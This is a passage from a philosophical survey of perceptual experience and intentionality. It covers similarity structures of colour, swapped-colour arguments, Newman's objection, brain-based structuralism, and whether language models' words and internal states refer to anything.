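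Another criticism is that naive realists may not need such a thin account. *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism* contends that Martin's argument depends on the false assumption that if one kind of internal state sometimes underlies a given sort of perception, no other kind ever does. Without that assumption, naive realists could say something positive about hallucinations, for example that some consist in representing a tomato and others in being aware of something purely subjective. This would avoid the trouble about the sleeper, but a defender of the objection could still ask what the tomato adds on any particular occasion when one of these states is present.

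Naive realism leaves the least room for describing an experience's character without mentioning an object. It holds that the tomato is part of the experience of seeing it, so a full description of what that experience is like has to include the tomato. If Martin is right, hallucinations also have to be described in terms of objects, although for a different reason. We can say that the brain in the vat is in a state that introspection could not distinguish from seeing a tomato. Smart would have agreed, but he thought such comparisons left out properties of the experience that scientists might discover. Martin thinks scientists could discover any number of facts about the brain without finding any further phenomenal character that the comparison leaves out.

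## Colours identified only by how alike they look

Naive realists describe the experience of seeing a tomato partly by mentioning the tomato. Another approach describes an experience only by comparing it with other experiences. An experience of orange, for example, is very similar to an experience of red, fairly similar to one of yellow, and not very similar to one of blue. Some philosophers and scientists think that enough comparisons would identify the experience completely, without mentioning oranges or anything else outside the person who has it.

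Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, quotes a remark by David Chalmers that helps to explain the appeal of this idea. Chalmers wrote that even if experiences are ineffable, the relations between them are not, and people have no trouble discussing which experiences are more alike or more intense. He credited the point to Moritz Schlick, who thought that people can communicate the form of their experiences even if not the content. For example, Norma can't tell Abby what orange looks like to her, but she can say that it looks more like red than like blue.

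Experiences of one kind, such as colour experiences, have a similarity structure, which is the pattern of likenesses and differences among them. These are relations within one person, like the difference in length between someone's legs and arms. But this does not settle the dispute between internalists and externalists, because an externalist such as Tye could agree that experiences of orange are like experiences of red and say that they are alike because the colours they represent are alike.

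### From ratings to a map

*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) explains how psychologists collect these comparisons. The psychologists may ask people whether purple or orange looks more like blue, or ask them to rate how alike two colours look. A computer then places the colours on a map, with similar colours close together.

Suppose Norma rates how different pairs of coloured chips look, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the greatest difference she can imagine. She gives blue and purple 0.3, blue and green 0.6, and purple and green 0.9. Because 0.3 and 0.6 add up to 0.9, the three colours fit on a line, with purple at 0, blue at 0.3 and green at 0.9.

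Other ratings need more than one dimension. Suppose the difference is 0.5 between red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red, and 0.7 between red and green and between yellow and blue. These colours cannot be placed on a line, because if red and green are each 0.5 from yellow, they must be either 1 apart or in the same place. But the four colours fit almost exactly at the corners of a square with sides of 0.5, whose diagonals are about 0.71.

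With dozens of colours, no map fits perfectly. Multidimensional scaling, the usual technique, looks for the positions with the least misfit. One simple measure of misfit is

Σ (rᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where rᵢⱼ is the rating for colours i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them on the map, and the sum covers every pair.

Maps that place hues by how alike they look form a ring, and Newton had already arranged the hues in a circle in 1704. The wavelengths of light lie on a line with violet and red at opposite ends, although violet looks rather like red. So these maps do not simply copy the physical spectrum.

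Smells are harder to map. Hans Henning, who denied that people can pick out a smell shared by several things, proposed in 1916 that smells form a prism with six pure smells at its corners. He and two collaborators had chosen the six on a walk through a botanical garden. Critics noticed that anyone who starts with six basic smells is likely to end up with a map that has six corners. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions a map of smells needs.

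One advantage of the method is that people find it easier to compare two experiences than to describe one. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, give the example of wine. It isn't obvious whether most people would find a dry red more like a sweet red or a dry white, but drinkers could answer without having a word for any of the tastes. A disadvantage is that the map shows only what people report. Paßler and Doerig call it a stand-in for the structure of experience, because someone under pressure might give misleading ratings, and a completely paralysed patient might have rich experiences but give no ratings.

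Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, distinguishes two claims about such maps. One is that similarity structure is all we can know about what experiences are like. The other is that there is nothing more to know, because experiences have no qualities apart from their relations to one another. The second claim is harder to believe. If someone saw red for a moment and never saw any other colour, her experience would still seem to have a definite character, although she would have no other colour experiences for it to resemble. A defender could count the colour experiences she might have had, but it would be strange if what red is like for her consisted in its likeness to experiences she will never have.

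### Swapping purple and green

If the similarity structure determines what each experience is like, two people with the same structure cannot have swapped colours. Suppose that purple chips give Abby the experience that green chips give Norma, and vice versa, while blue chips look the same to both. When Abby compares a blue chip with a purple one, she has the same two experiences as Norma comparing blue with green, so she gives the same similarity rating as Norma does for blue and green.

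| Chips | Norma's ratings | Abby's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and purple | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Blue and green | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Purple and green | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Abby uses every colour word correctly, but the swap shows up in her ratings. If Norma's ratings had been 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, blue would be exactly halfway between purple and green, and Abby's ratings would be the same as Norma's. The swap would turn the map around without changing any distance on it, so no one could detect it from the ratings.

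Whether ratings could reveal a swap therefore depends on whether the map has a symmetry, a way of rearranging the colours that leaves every distance the same. C. L. Hardin and others have argued that human colour space has no such symmetry. The strongest yellow looks much lighter than the strongest blue. Dark yellow becomes brown, which people think of as a different colour, whereas dark blue is still blue. People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. If Abby's blues and yellows were swapped, a lemon would look darker to her than a cornflower, and she would eventually report this.

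We could try to hide this by swapping light and dark too. Snow would then look to Abby as coal looks to Norma. Abby would have learned to call the darker of two experiences "lighter", so she would agree that the lemon is lighter than the cornflower. But brown things would now look pale blue to her, and lemons a deeper blue. She would probably wonder why everybody else treats brown as a separate colour rather than a shade of yellow.

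So any swap of all of a person's colours would probably affect what that person says. But small asymmetries would be easy to miss. If blue were really 0.44 from purple and 0.46 from green, and Abby's ratings varied by 0.05 from one day to the next, detecting a swap would take a great many ratings.

Sydney Shoemaker replied to the argument from asymmetry that even if our colour space is lopsided, other creatures could have a symmetrical one. This possibility is a problem for the view that character consists in similarity structure. Suppose a creature rates the difference between purple and green at 0.9, as large as any between colours it sees, and the difference between blue and each of them at 0.45. Purple and green then fit the same description on the map, since each is 0.45 from blue and 0.9 from the other. The two experiences must differ in some way that the map does not specify. A structuralist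 could look for the difference in the colours' links to other things, such as moods or memories, but a creature might have no such links, or symmetrical ones.

Defenders of the relational approach often appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. Hendren and colleagues explain that, by this lemma, an object's relations to all the others in its category characterise it completely "up to isomorphism", meaning that the relations cannot distinguish objects with the same structure. The lemma also doesn't establish whether experiences behave like objects in a category, so it can't show that red is nothing more than its relations to other experiences.

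### Newman's objection

On a lopsided map, every colour has a unique place. Of Norma's three colours, only purple is 0.3 and 0.9 away from the other two. But three musical notes might also differ by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the lowest note would then have the same place among the notes as purple has among the colours, so having a unique place on a map does not make an experience one of purple.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. On his view, we know that some relation with a certain pattern holds among things, but not what the relation is. Newman answered that any collection of things has any pattern you like, "provided there are the right number of them".

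We can assign a number to each pair among a fork, a hat and an umbrella: 0.3 to the fork and the hat, 0.6 to the hat and the umbrella, and 0.9 to the fork and the umbrella. The three objects then stand in a relation with exactly the pattern of Norma's colours. The relation is arbitrary, but in mathematics a relation is only a set of ordered lists, so we can write down one with this pattern for any three things. So if somebody tells us that Norma has three experiences, and that some relation among them has this pattern, we learn only that she has three experiences.

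The natural answer is that we mean one particular relation, which is how alike the colours look to Norma. This seems right, but it adds something to the description that is not purely structural. Only someone who already knows what it is for two experiences to be alike can understand the description. This matters little when one person is describing her colours to another, since both have compared experiences before.

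Kleiner thinks this problem is worse for theories of consciousness meant to apply to animals and machines. We can show another person which relation we mean by giving examples in a shared language, but a bat has no language, and Kleiner says language models do not use language as we do. A theory may specify an elaborate mathematical structure for the experiences of such a system, as integrated information theory does. But if the theory implies only that the experiences stand in some relation or other that has this structure, we learn only how many elements there are.

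Philosophers have proposed several solutions to this problem. Chalmers counts only natural relations, which would include looking alike and exclude the relation we invented for the fork and the hat. Kleiner objects that ideas about which relations are natural may change as science advances, and that experiences do not come with mathematical relations already attached. Holger Lyre follows Russell in saying that we are directly acquainted with some relations in space and time, which our sense organs carry over into the brain. Lyre's proposal is more promising for shapes than for colours. William Seager concludes that experiences must have intrinsic qualities as well as a structure, and so gives up the idea that structure is all there is to them.

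Hendren and colleagues, who defend integrated information theory, suggest that each colour experience has its own complicated inner structure, and that colours look alike because their inner structures are alike. They admit that nobody can find this structure by introspection, since red just seems uniformly red. They call the structure a "color kernel", a placeholder name for something still undiscovered.

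Kleiner's own answer is to require something in the experience that comes and goes with the relation. Suppose Norma is looking at blue and purple chips, which are 0.3 apart and have a certain felt closeness. If we swap them for another pair that is 0.3 apart, the closeness should remain, but if we swap them for a pair that is 0.6 apart, it should disappear. A relation counts as part of the structure of experience only if some felt property survives exactly those changes that preserve the relation. A relation we made up by writing a list would normally fail this test, because nothing Norma feels would come and go with it.

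The test relies on changes that preserve a relation, so it doesn't work for a relation that has no symmetry. Kleiner thinks no felt property could match such a relation anyway. This need not rule out lopsided maps. Norma's first set of ratings has no symmetry as a whole, but we can break it into simpler relations that have symmetry, such as being 0.3 apart.

This answers Newman's objection, because saying that a person's experiences have a certain structure is no longer trivial. But it doesn't help with the three musical notes, which could pass the same test with the same pattern because there is a felt closeness between notes too.

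### Similarities in the brain and in the world

Neurophenomenal structuralists hold that the similarity structure of experiences matches a structure in the brain. If blue looks more like purple than like orange, the brain state underlying the experience of blue should also be more like the one for purple than the one for orange. This approach lets researchers look for the basis of an experience without first deciding which brain processes are conscious, and it gives internalists a new argument.

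Pautz, in *Experiences Are Representations*, compares a bunch of purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf. The ball looks much more like the grapes than like the leaf. But its reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength, is not more like that of the grapes by any natural measure, and if anything it is more like that of the leaf. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2013), whom Pautz quotes, found that activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, better matches how alike colours look. They scanned people looking at 12 colours and report that similar colours produce similar patterns of activity there.

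Pautz gives a similar example for smell. Citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, and R-carvone smells of mint. R-limonene is chemically closer to R-carvone than to citral, since R-limonene and R-carvone both contain a ring of six carbon atoms, while citral is an open chain. Howard and colleagues (2009) found that smells which people rated as more alike produced more similar patterns in the posterior piriform cortex, part of the brain's system for smell. In that area, R-limonene's pattern is closer to citral's than to R-carvone's.

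Sounds show the same kind of mismatch with the physical world. The syllables "da" and "ta" differ in how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate after the mouth opens. If an experimenter gradually lengthens this delay, listeners hear "da" until it reaches about 30 milliseconds, and then abruptly hear "ta". When the intensity of a simple tone goes up tenfold, its loudness only about doubles.

In Pautz's argument against Dretske and Tye, these findings work together:

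1. On a tracking theory, the character of an experience depends entirely on the properties that it represents.
2. So experiences of blue and purple should be more alike than experiences of blue and green only if the properties they represent are more alike.
3. Tye identifies these properties with reflectances, and the reflectances are not more alike.
4. The patterns in V4 are more alike.
5. So the best explanation of how alike the experiences are lies in the brain.

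Pautz stresses that the argument needs experiences to match the outside world badly and the brain well. Externalists could easily accept it if people's brains merely changed whenever their experiences did, because a brain has to change to track a different colour.

Pautz also imagines your twin from another species, whose nose responds to the same chemical properties as yours. The twin's brain is wired differently, so its response to R-limonene is closer to its response to R-carvone, and the twin sorts R-limonene with the mints. Pautz concludes that R-limonene smells minty to the twin, although a theory based only on the properties tracked implies that it smells of citrus. The case resembles Aydede's example of Eve, but Pautz supports his verdict with the experiments rather than intuitions about duplicates. The experiments don't cover creatures like the twin, so we have to assume that the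 connection found in people would also hold in the twin.

### How strong is the argument?

The close match between brain activity and people's ratings of how alike two colours look is less surprising given that the brain produces the ratings. Some state of the brain must carry the information they express, whatever fixes the character of experience. Paßler and Doerig point out that researchers who compare brain activity with ratings are comparing it with behaviour, not directly with experience. They also warn against searching the brain for whichever pattern fits best, because a pattern might fit by accident, as an ant's trail in the sand might happen to look like Winston Churchill. The pattern should also help to produce the ratings. This is a stricter test, but an externalist would also expect some pattern in the brain to pass it.

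In Brouwer and Heeger's study, responses to colours in visual area V4 clustered by colour category when people were naming the colours, but not when they were attending to another task. Colours may look more sharply divided to someone who is naming them, or V4 may reflect how people are sorting the colours as well as how the colours look.

Similarities in how colours look don't match similarities in reflectance well, and this is a more serious problem for externalists. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert answer that colours look more alike when they share a hue. Purple is a reddish blue, so the grapes and the ball are both bluish, while a pure green leaf is not. On this view, being bluish is a complicated physical property that groups together very different reflectances, and the experiences of the ball and the grapes are alike because both represent something bluish. This gives the right similarities,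 but it is hard to say what all bluish reflectances have in common except their effect on human eyes and brains. An externalist could accept that and say that evolution gave our visual states the function of detecting this odd group of surfaces. The brain would then help to explain why we detect bluishness, but the property itself would still determine the character of the experience.

Hilbert and Klein, in *No problem*, defend tracking representationalism against Pautz, though they do not believe it. They find parts of it plausible, such as the claim that experiences have contents about the external world, and set out to undermine Pautz's motivation for some of his claims. Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, replied that the theory goes against decades of research on perception and the brain, and that both sides had overlooked this while arguing about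 intuitions.

Naive realists can answer differently because many think colours are objective properties of things but not identical with reflectances. The ball's blue may then be like the grapes' purple even if the reflectances are not alike. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that Pautz's evidence therefore adds no real weight to the case against naive realism, whose defenders already had reasons to think of colours this way. Pautz objects that the connection between reflectances and colours would be completely unsystematic. Similar surfaces would have dissimilar colours for no reason, and it would be a brute fact that "da" turns into "ta" at 30 milliseconds rather than 40.

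Bill Brewer suggested to Pautz that this is not so unusual, since a beautiful painting may look more like an ugly painting than like another beautiful one. Pautz replied that beauty may depend partly on our emotional responses, which do differ between beautiful and ugly paintings. Brewer also suggested that evolution could have produced the similarities in the brain, if our ancestors developed similar brain states for detecting colours that were really similar. This might explain the good match inside the head, but only if being sensitive to those similarities helped our ancestors survive, which an internalist does not need to assume.

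Pautz's argument is strong against the simple view that colours look alike because surfaces are physically alike. It is less decisive against externalists who accept that we detect properties that matter only to creatures like us. The argument concerns how alike experiences are, so it cannot show that the brain determines everything about them. Swapping purple and green on the symmetrical version of Norma's map would leave all the similarities, and therefore the evidence, unchanged.

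### Matching two people's colours without labels

To check whether Norma's table agrees with Abby's, we compare Norma's rating of the blue and purple chips with Abby's rating of the same pair. This assumes that the experience a chip causes in Norma corresponds to the one it causes in Abby, which is what someone worried about swapped colours doubts. Unsupervised alignment avoids this assumption by removing the labels from both tables and looking for the pairing of Norma's colour experiences with Abby's that makes the ratings agree best.

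There are six ways to pair Norma's three colours with Abby's. If we pair each chip with itself, Norma's first set of ratings and Abby's differ by 0.3 for blue and purple, 0.3 for blue and green, and nothing for purple and green, for a total of 0.6. If we pair Norma's purple with Abby's green and Norma's green with Abby's purple, the total difference is 0. The other four pairings give 0.6 or 1.2. So we can find the swap without knowing which chip caused which rating. With the symmetrical ratings, two pairings give 0, and we cannot choose between them by this method.

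Three colours are easy to check by hand, but 93 colours have more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings. Researchers therefore use Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, a technique that looks for the pairing T with the smallest value of

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

D and D′ are the two tables, and Tᵢₖ is how strongly the pairing links colour i in the first table to colour k in the second. The sum is small when colours that are far apart in one table are matched with colours that are far apart in the other.

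Hendren and colleagues discuss *Is my "red" your "red"?*, in which Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2025) used this technique. Kawakita and colleagues collected similarity ratings of 93 colours, enough to cover the 4,278 pairs of different colours. When they compared groups of people with typical colour vision, the computer's best pairing matched reds with reds and blues with blues without using colour labels, but they could not align the structures of typical and colour-blind observers. This makes sense, because a red and a green that look very different to most people may look similar to someone who is red-green colour-blind.

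The result is good evidence that people with typical colour vision usually share a similarity structure, and against the idea that swaps like Abby's are common. But the successful alignment was between groups, and in a large group the other members' ratings would outweigh those of one person with swapped colours. A swap that left every similarity unchanged would also go undetected, however many people took part. Hendren and colleagues accept that two experiences must have matching relations to be the same, but that matching relations are not direct evidence that the experiences are the same.

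### A language model's colour ratings

Kawakita and colleagues (2024) also applied the technique to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. They asked the models to rate the similarity of the same 93 colours. GPT-4's ratings aligned closely with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's ratings of how alike colours are agreed closely with people's, whether it received pictures or only text. So the model did not need to process an image of a colour to place it correctly among the others. People who see colours wrote most of the text it learned from, and they often mention reddish oranges but hardly ever reddish greens. A person blind from birth can also learn from conversation that orange is more like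 red than like blue. GPT-4's agreement with people therefore does not show that it had colour experiences like ours.

A much simpler system could give ratings quite close to Norma's. Paint manufacturers use standard formulas to calculate, from measurements of two colours, how different they will look. A short program could apply such a formula, and nobody thinks that the program would see anything. Its ratings would have roughly the right pattern because researchers fitted the formula to the judgements of people who see colours.

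GPT-4 is far more complicated than a formula, and its ratings could come from something more like perception, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they do. Kleiner points out that any experiment on conscious experience begins with a decision about which organisms to count as conscious. In Kawakita's study of people, everyone already agreed that the participants had colour experiences, and the only question was whether those experiences had the same structure. With a language model, we would first need a reason to think it has any experiences to compare.

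A poor match doesn't show that experience is absent, either. Colour-blind people have colour experiences, yet their ratings matched typical observers' less closely than GPT-4's did.

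## The words and internal states of a language model

A language model can rate colours much as people do whether or not it has colour experiences. It may be easier to find out whether anything in the model is *about* something than whether it has such experiences. A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the program until its predictions fit a huge collection of text. If the program then produces the sentence "Lemons are sour", readers take the sentence to be about lemons, but that may be a fact only about the readers. The model has its own intentional states about lemons only if something about the model makes those states about lemons.

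### Original and derived intentionality

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because people who write and read shopping lists use it that way. The list has derived intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing has only because others interpret it. The shopper's belief that the milk has run out seems different, since it would be about milk even if nobody interpreted it. Such a belief has original intentionality, which is aboutness that a system has by itself.

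"By itself" here means without an interpreter, not without an environment. If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, Oscar's thoughts about water depend on the liquid in the lakes around him but not on anyone interpreting him. So a machine's states could have original intentionality even if the states of a duplicate machine elsewhere were about something else.

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough for original intentionality. He imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the characters' shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't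 understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer would not understand Chinese by running a program either, since he is doing just what a computer does when it runs one.

One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's critics think this shows only that the man wouldn't notice any understanding that the memorised program produced.

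According to the robot reply, the symbols mean nothing because they have no connection with the things they stand for, and putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms would supply that connection. Searle thought that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough to give them meaning. He also thought the connections would add nothing, because the man in the room would not know if some of the symbols he received came from a camera, or if some that he passed out moved the robot's arms.

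In his answer, Searle assumes that the man would be able to tell if a symbol he was handling were about hamburgers. An externalist has no reason to accept this. In 1750 Oscar could not have told anyone that his thoughts were about H2O. Similarly, the man in the robot may be handling symbols about hamburgers without knowing it. He would not understand them, but a symbol can have a meaning even if the person handling it does not understand it.

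Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction itself. In a 1987 essay, he described a drinks machine in the United States that goes into a certain state, Q, whenever someone inserts a quarter. Its owners move it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight as a quarter. Going into Q in response to a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake in the United States, but it is correct once the owners have installed the machine in Panama to collect balboas. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett saw no fact about what Q really means beyond the job people have given the machine.

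He thought the only difference between people and the machine is that natural selection shaped people and an owner shaped the machine. On his view, our brain states get their meaning from the functions they served for our ancestors, so their meaning is imprecise wherever those functions were. He concluded that nothing has original intentionality in Searle's sense, which requires a definite meaning that doesn't depend on a history of design.

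This is a good objection to Searle's picture, but it doesn't show that our thoughts have meaning in the way a shopping list does. A list gets its meaning from the thoughts of the person who wrote it, and natural selection has no thoughts. If natural selection gives a brain state the function of detecting milk, the state is about milk without anyone interpreting it that way. That counts as original intentionality on the definition above. A similar history might give a machine's states meaning, and a language model's long training might be such a history.

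### Ants, a text message and Peano

The words a model produces may have meanings even if its internal states do not. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) begins with a picnic where some ants leave a trail that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone.

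A language model's output can seem like the ants' trail. A model trained on text alone has never touched or tasted an apple. It has received only strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols does not determine what they refer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke is in much the same position. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read one short article, which consisted of that false sentence. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel and not of Peano. He still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to Peano himself. A model that learns the name from the same article gets a word with the same history. Luke doesn't need to know that history for his word to refer, so it should not matter that the model has no access to it.

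On this view, a model trained on text alone can produce words that refer if it belongs to a community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary conversation is some evidence that it does, though they don't claim to have shown this. They also ask what else membership might require, such as an intention to use words as the community does. This intention can't be an explicit thought about reference, because small children refer to things without one. It might be something less demanding that children have and ants lack, and whether a model has it is an open question.

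They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and one day he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Most people would say that he had referred to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and we naturally suppose that he wants to get out, whereas people doubt that a language model wants or intends anything.

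Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) develop this doubt in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, arguing that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that a model cannot plausibly have those intentions. They deny that deference to other speakers could replace these intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly compares people who find meaning in ChatGPT's answers to those who once read the future in sheep's livers. That comparison seems unfair, because a model's use of "Peano" depends on what people have written about Peano, while a sheep's liver has no connection with the future events it was used to predict.

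Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, criticises Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to history. Drawing on work on contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another, he argues that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. Pressing the left-hand button on a vending machine explains why it delivered crisps rather than chocolate, but not why it delivers anything at all. Likewise, the lakes on Earth may explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ without explaining how it comes to refer. If reference also requires something about speakers' minds, a model might share the word's history but lack that further requirement. Koch, on the other hand, defends a causal theory like Kripke's on which models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference.

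### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that externalism works best for names and words like "water". It is much less clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. Words like "here" and "us" raise a different problem, because their reference depends on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind. When a model produces "here", the word may not pick out any place.

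Baggio and Murphy also doubt that the world contains what our sentences seem to describe. Suppose John and James are chasing each other. We can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Both sentences may be accurate, yet no single event can be both skilful and unskilful. They take this to show that the sentences reflect how people think about the chase more than how the world is divided up. An externalist could answer that there were two simultaneous chasings, one by each man.

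Baggio and Murphy themselves think a word is a kind of instruction to other systems in the brain, such as those for planning and reasoning. On their view, it is people who refer to things, not words by themselves. Luke's message and the ants' trail look the same, but we suspect an intention behind the message. An internalist does not require a machine to have any contact with the world. But Baggio and Murphy think that models also lack the internal systems a speaker needs, so a model trained on text alone fails by the internalist's standard as well.

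One of their arguments seems to support their opponents' view. They ask whether anyone would care about a model that learned only from photographs of ant trails, even if it became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia, and they think obviously not. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the ants' marks have no history of referring to anything. If the two models were internally identical and we still thought only one wrote about Peano, the difference would have to lie in the history.

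Baggio and Murphy want to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano contains errors, which would be impossible if its sentences were about nobody. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons, even though the model cannot refer to them, in the sense that the text has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. The text's aboutness then depends on human language, which is close to what philosophers call derived intentionality.

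Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a language model's words refer, the model may likewise have no intentional states. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano because of its history, though the encyclopedia has no beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that whether a model's words refer is a separate question from whether the model itself refers to anything.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, look for cases that an encyclopedia could not produce, and focus on new names. Suppose a user describes a stray cat in her garden and a model proposes to call it Biscuit. In the rest of the conversation "Biscuit" refers to that cat, although nobody in the training text used the name for it. A simple explanation would be that the model intended to name the cat.

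Dennett's interpretationism makes that explanation easy to give, since it says that a system has beliefs and intentions if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it does. Very simple creatures might have them by this standard. Another explanation is that the user gave the name its reference when she accepted it, as people do when they pick a baby's name from a list. This seems less natural when a program invents a name for something that nobody ever reads about, so cases without a user are worth looking for.

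### What training could give a model's states

Searle asked whether a computer understands anything. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked the narrower question of how the symbols inside a computer could have meanings that did not come from the people using it. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to others, so the learner never reaches the things the characters stand for.

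Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same problem for language models, which calculate with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They illustrate it with a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people. Its replies may be sensible, but they seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

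Coelho Mollo and Millière think that connecting the octopus's words with sights and sounds, as many researchers would want to do, would not explain what makes the words about coconuts, because an image of a coconut inside a system is another representation that needs the same explanation. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a model that learns to predict how such recordings continue. The model's states for words would have rich links to its states for sights and movements. But it would learn from recordings, just as a language model learns from text, and would have no more direct contact with coconuts than a language model has.

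They instead require a connection between a state and the thing it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière later summarised the two conditions for this connection. The state must carry information about the thing, and training, learning or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition allows for error, as in Dretske's account of experience.

Their main argument that some language models meet both conditions concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a chatbot. It can be set out as follows:

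1. What people write depends on how the world is, so text carries information about the world.
2. Training on text therefore produces internal states that carry such information, for example about where cities are.
3. Fine-tuning favours accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.
4. Some states survive fine-tuning because the information they carry makes the answers accurate.
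5. So these states have the function of carrying this information, and they represent the world.

Step 1 seems right. The chain from a city to a model's states runs through many people, but so does the chain from an ancient battle to a student's beliefs about it. Step 4 is less secure. If fine-tuning relies on people to choose the better answer, it favours whatever those people approve of. If they all believe a popular myth, the states that survive will be those that help the model repeat it. We might then say that the states have the function of tracking what people believe. The argument is stronger when something other than opinion determines whether an answer succeeds, as when a computer runs code the model wrote.

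Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative claim about models that have learned only to predict text. Such a model succeeds when its prediction matches the text, whether or not the text is true. But in some areas it can predict well only by keeping track of whatever produced the text. When researchers trained models to predict legal moves in a board game, they found internal states that encoded the positions of the pieces, and altering these states altered the predicted moves. Board games are an unusually favourable case, however, because a complete list of moves determines the position, while the words of a novel or newspaper do not determine the situation they describe.

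Another kind of evidence comes from experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Patel and Pavlick made small grids out of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a direction such as left or north-east. They showed GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, how a few directions matched positions in the grid. It could then name directions it had not seen matched, even when they rotated the whole grid. So GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions are related.

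The rotated worlds also show the limit of this result. Like a symmetrical map of colours, the pattern of relations among the directions did not determine which way was up, so GPT-3 had to get that from the examples. This is Newman's problem again, and it is why Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations among representations cannot provide reference without some further link to the world.

Their account makes a model's content depend on its history. Suppose a faulty computer filled its memory with random numbers that, by coincidence, exactly matched those in a trained chatbot. The program would give the same answers, but on this account its states would represent nothing, because training had not selected them. This conclusion does not apply to an ordinary copy of the chatbot, whose numbers result from the training. Anyone who found Dretske's verdict on Swampman hard to accept may find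 this one easier, because it concerns representation rather than feeling.

The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the later summary, pointed out that engineers tune a heating system's controller until its internal states guide it successfully, so these states seem to qualify. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they do not claim that a system with representations has a mind or understands anything. But then a language model could satisfy their account and still be far from having beliefs. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks instead whether models might be just as successful without any such link to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the link to things in the world is the one that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

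Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 2005 that a mind need not begin with the outside world, an idea he called "interior grounding". Roughly, the higher levels of a developing brain could first learn to predict and control simpler structures inside the same brain, and only later apply these skills to signals from outside. If this is possible, a state might get its first content from something else inside the system. It would be right or wrong about that thing, and the system would need no outside sensor to check. Minsky was writing about how minds develop, not about text predictors, but his proposal gives a reason to look for states of a language model that are about other states of the same model, since researchers can examine both the state and what it is about.

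### Naming a feature by its cause or its effect

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that recur when the model processes texts of a certain kind. A feature needs a label to be useful to people.

One way to label a feature is to run a large amount of text through the model and describe what the passages that activate the feature most strongly have in common. Another is to strengthen the feature artificially and see which words become more likely in the output. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in one of the company's Claude models that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. When they strengthened this feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge and even described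 itself as the bridge, so both methods gave the same label.

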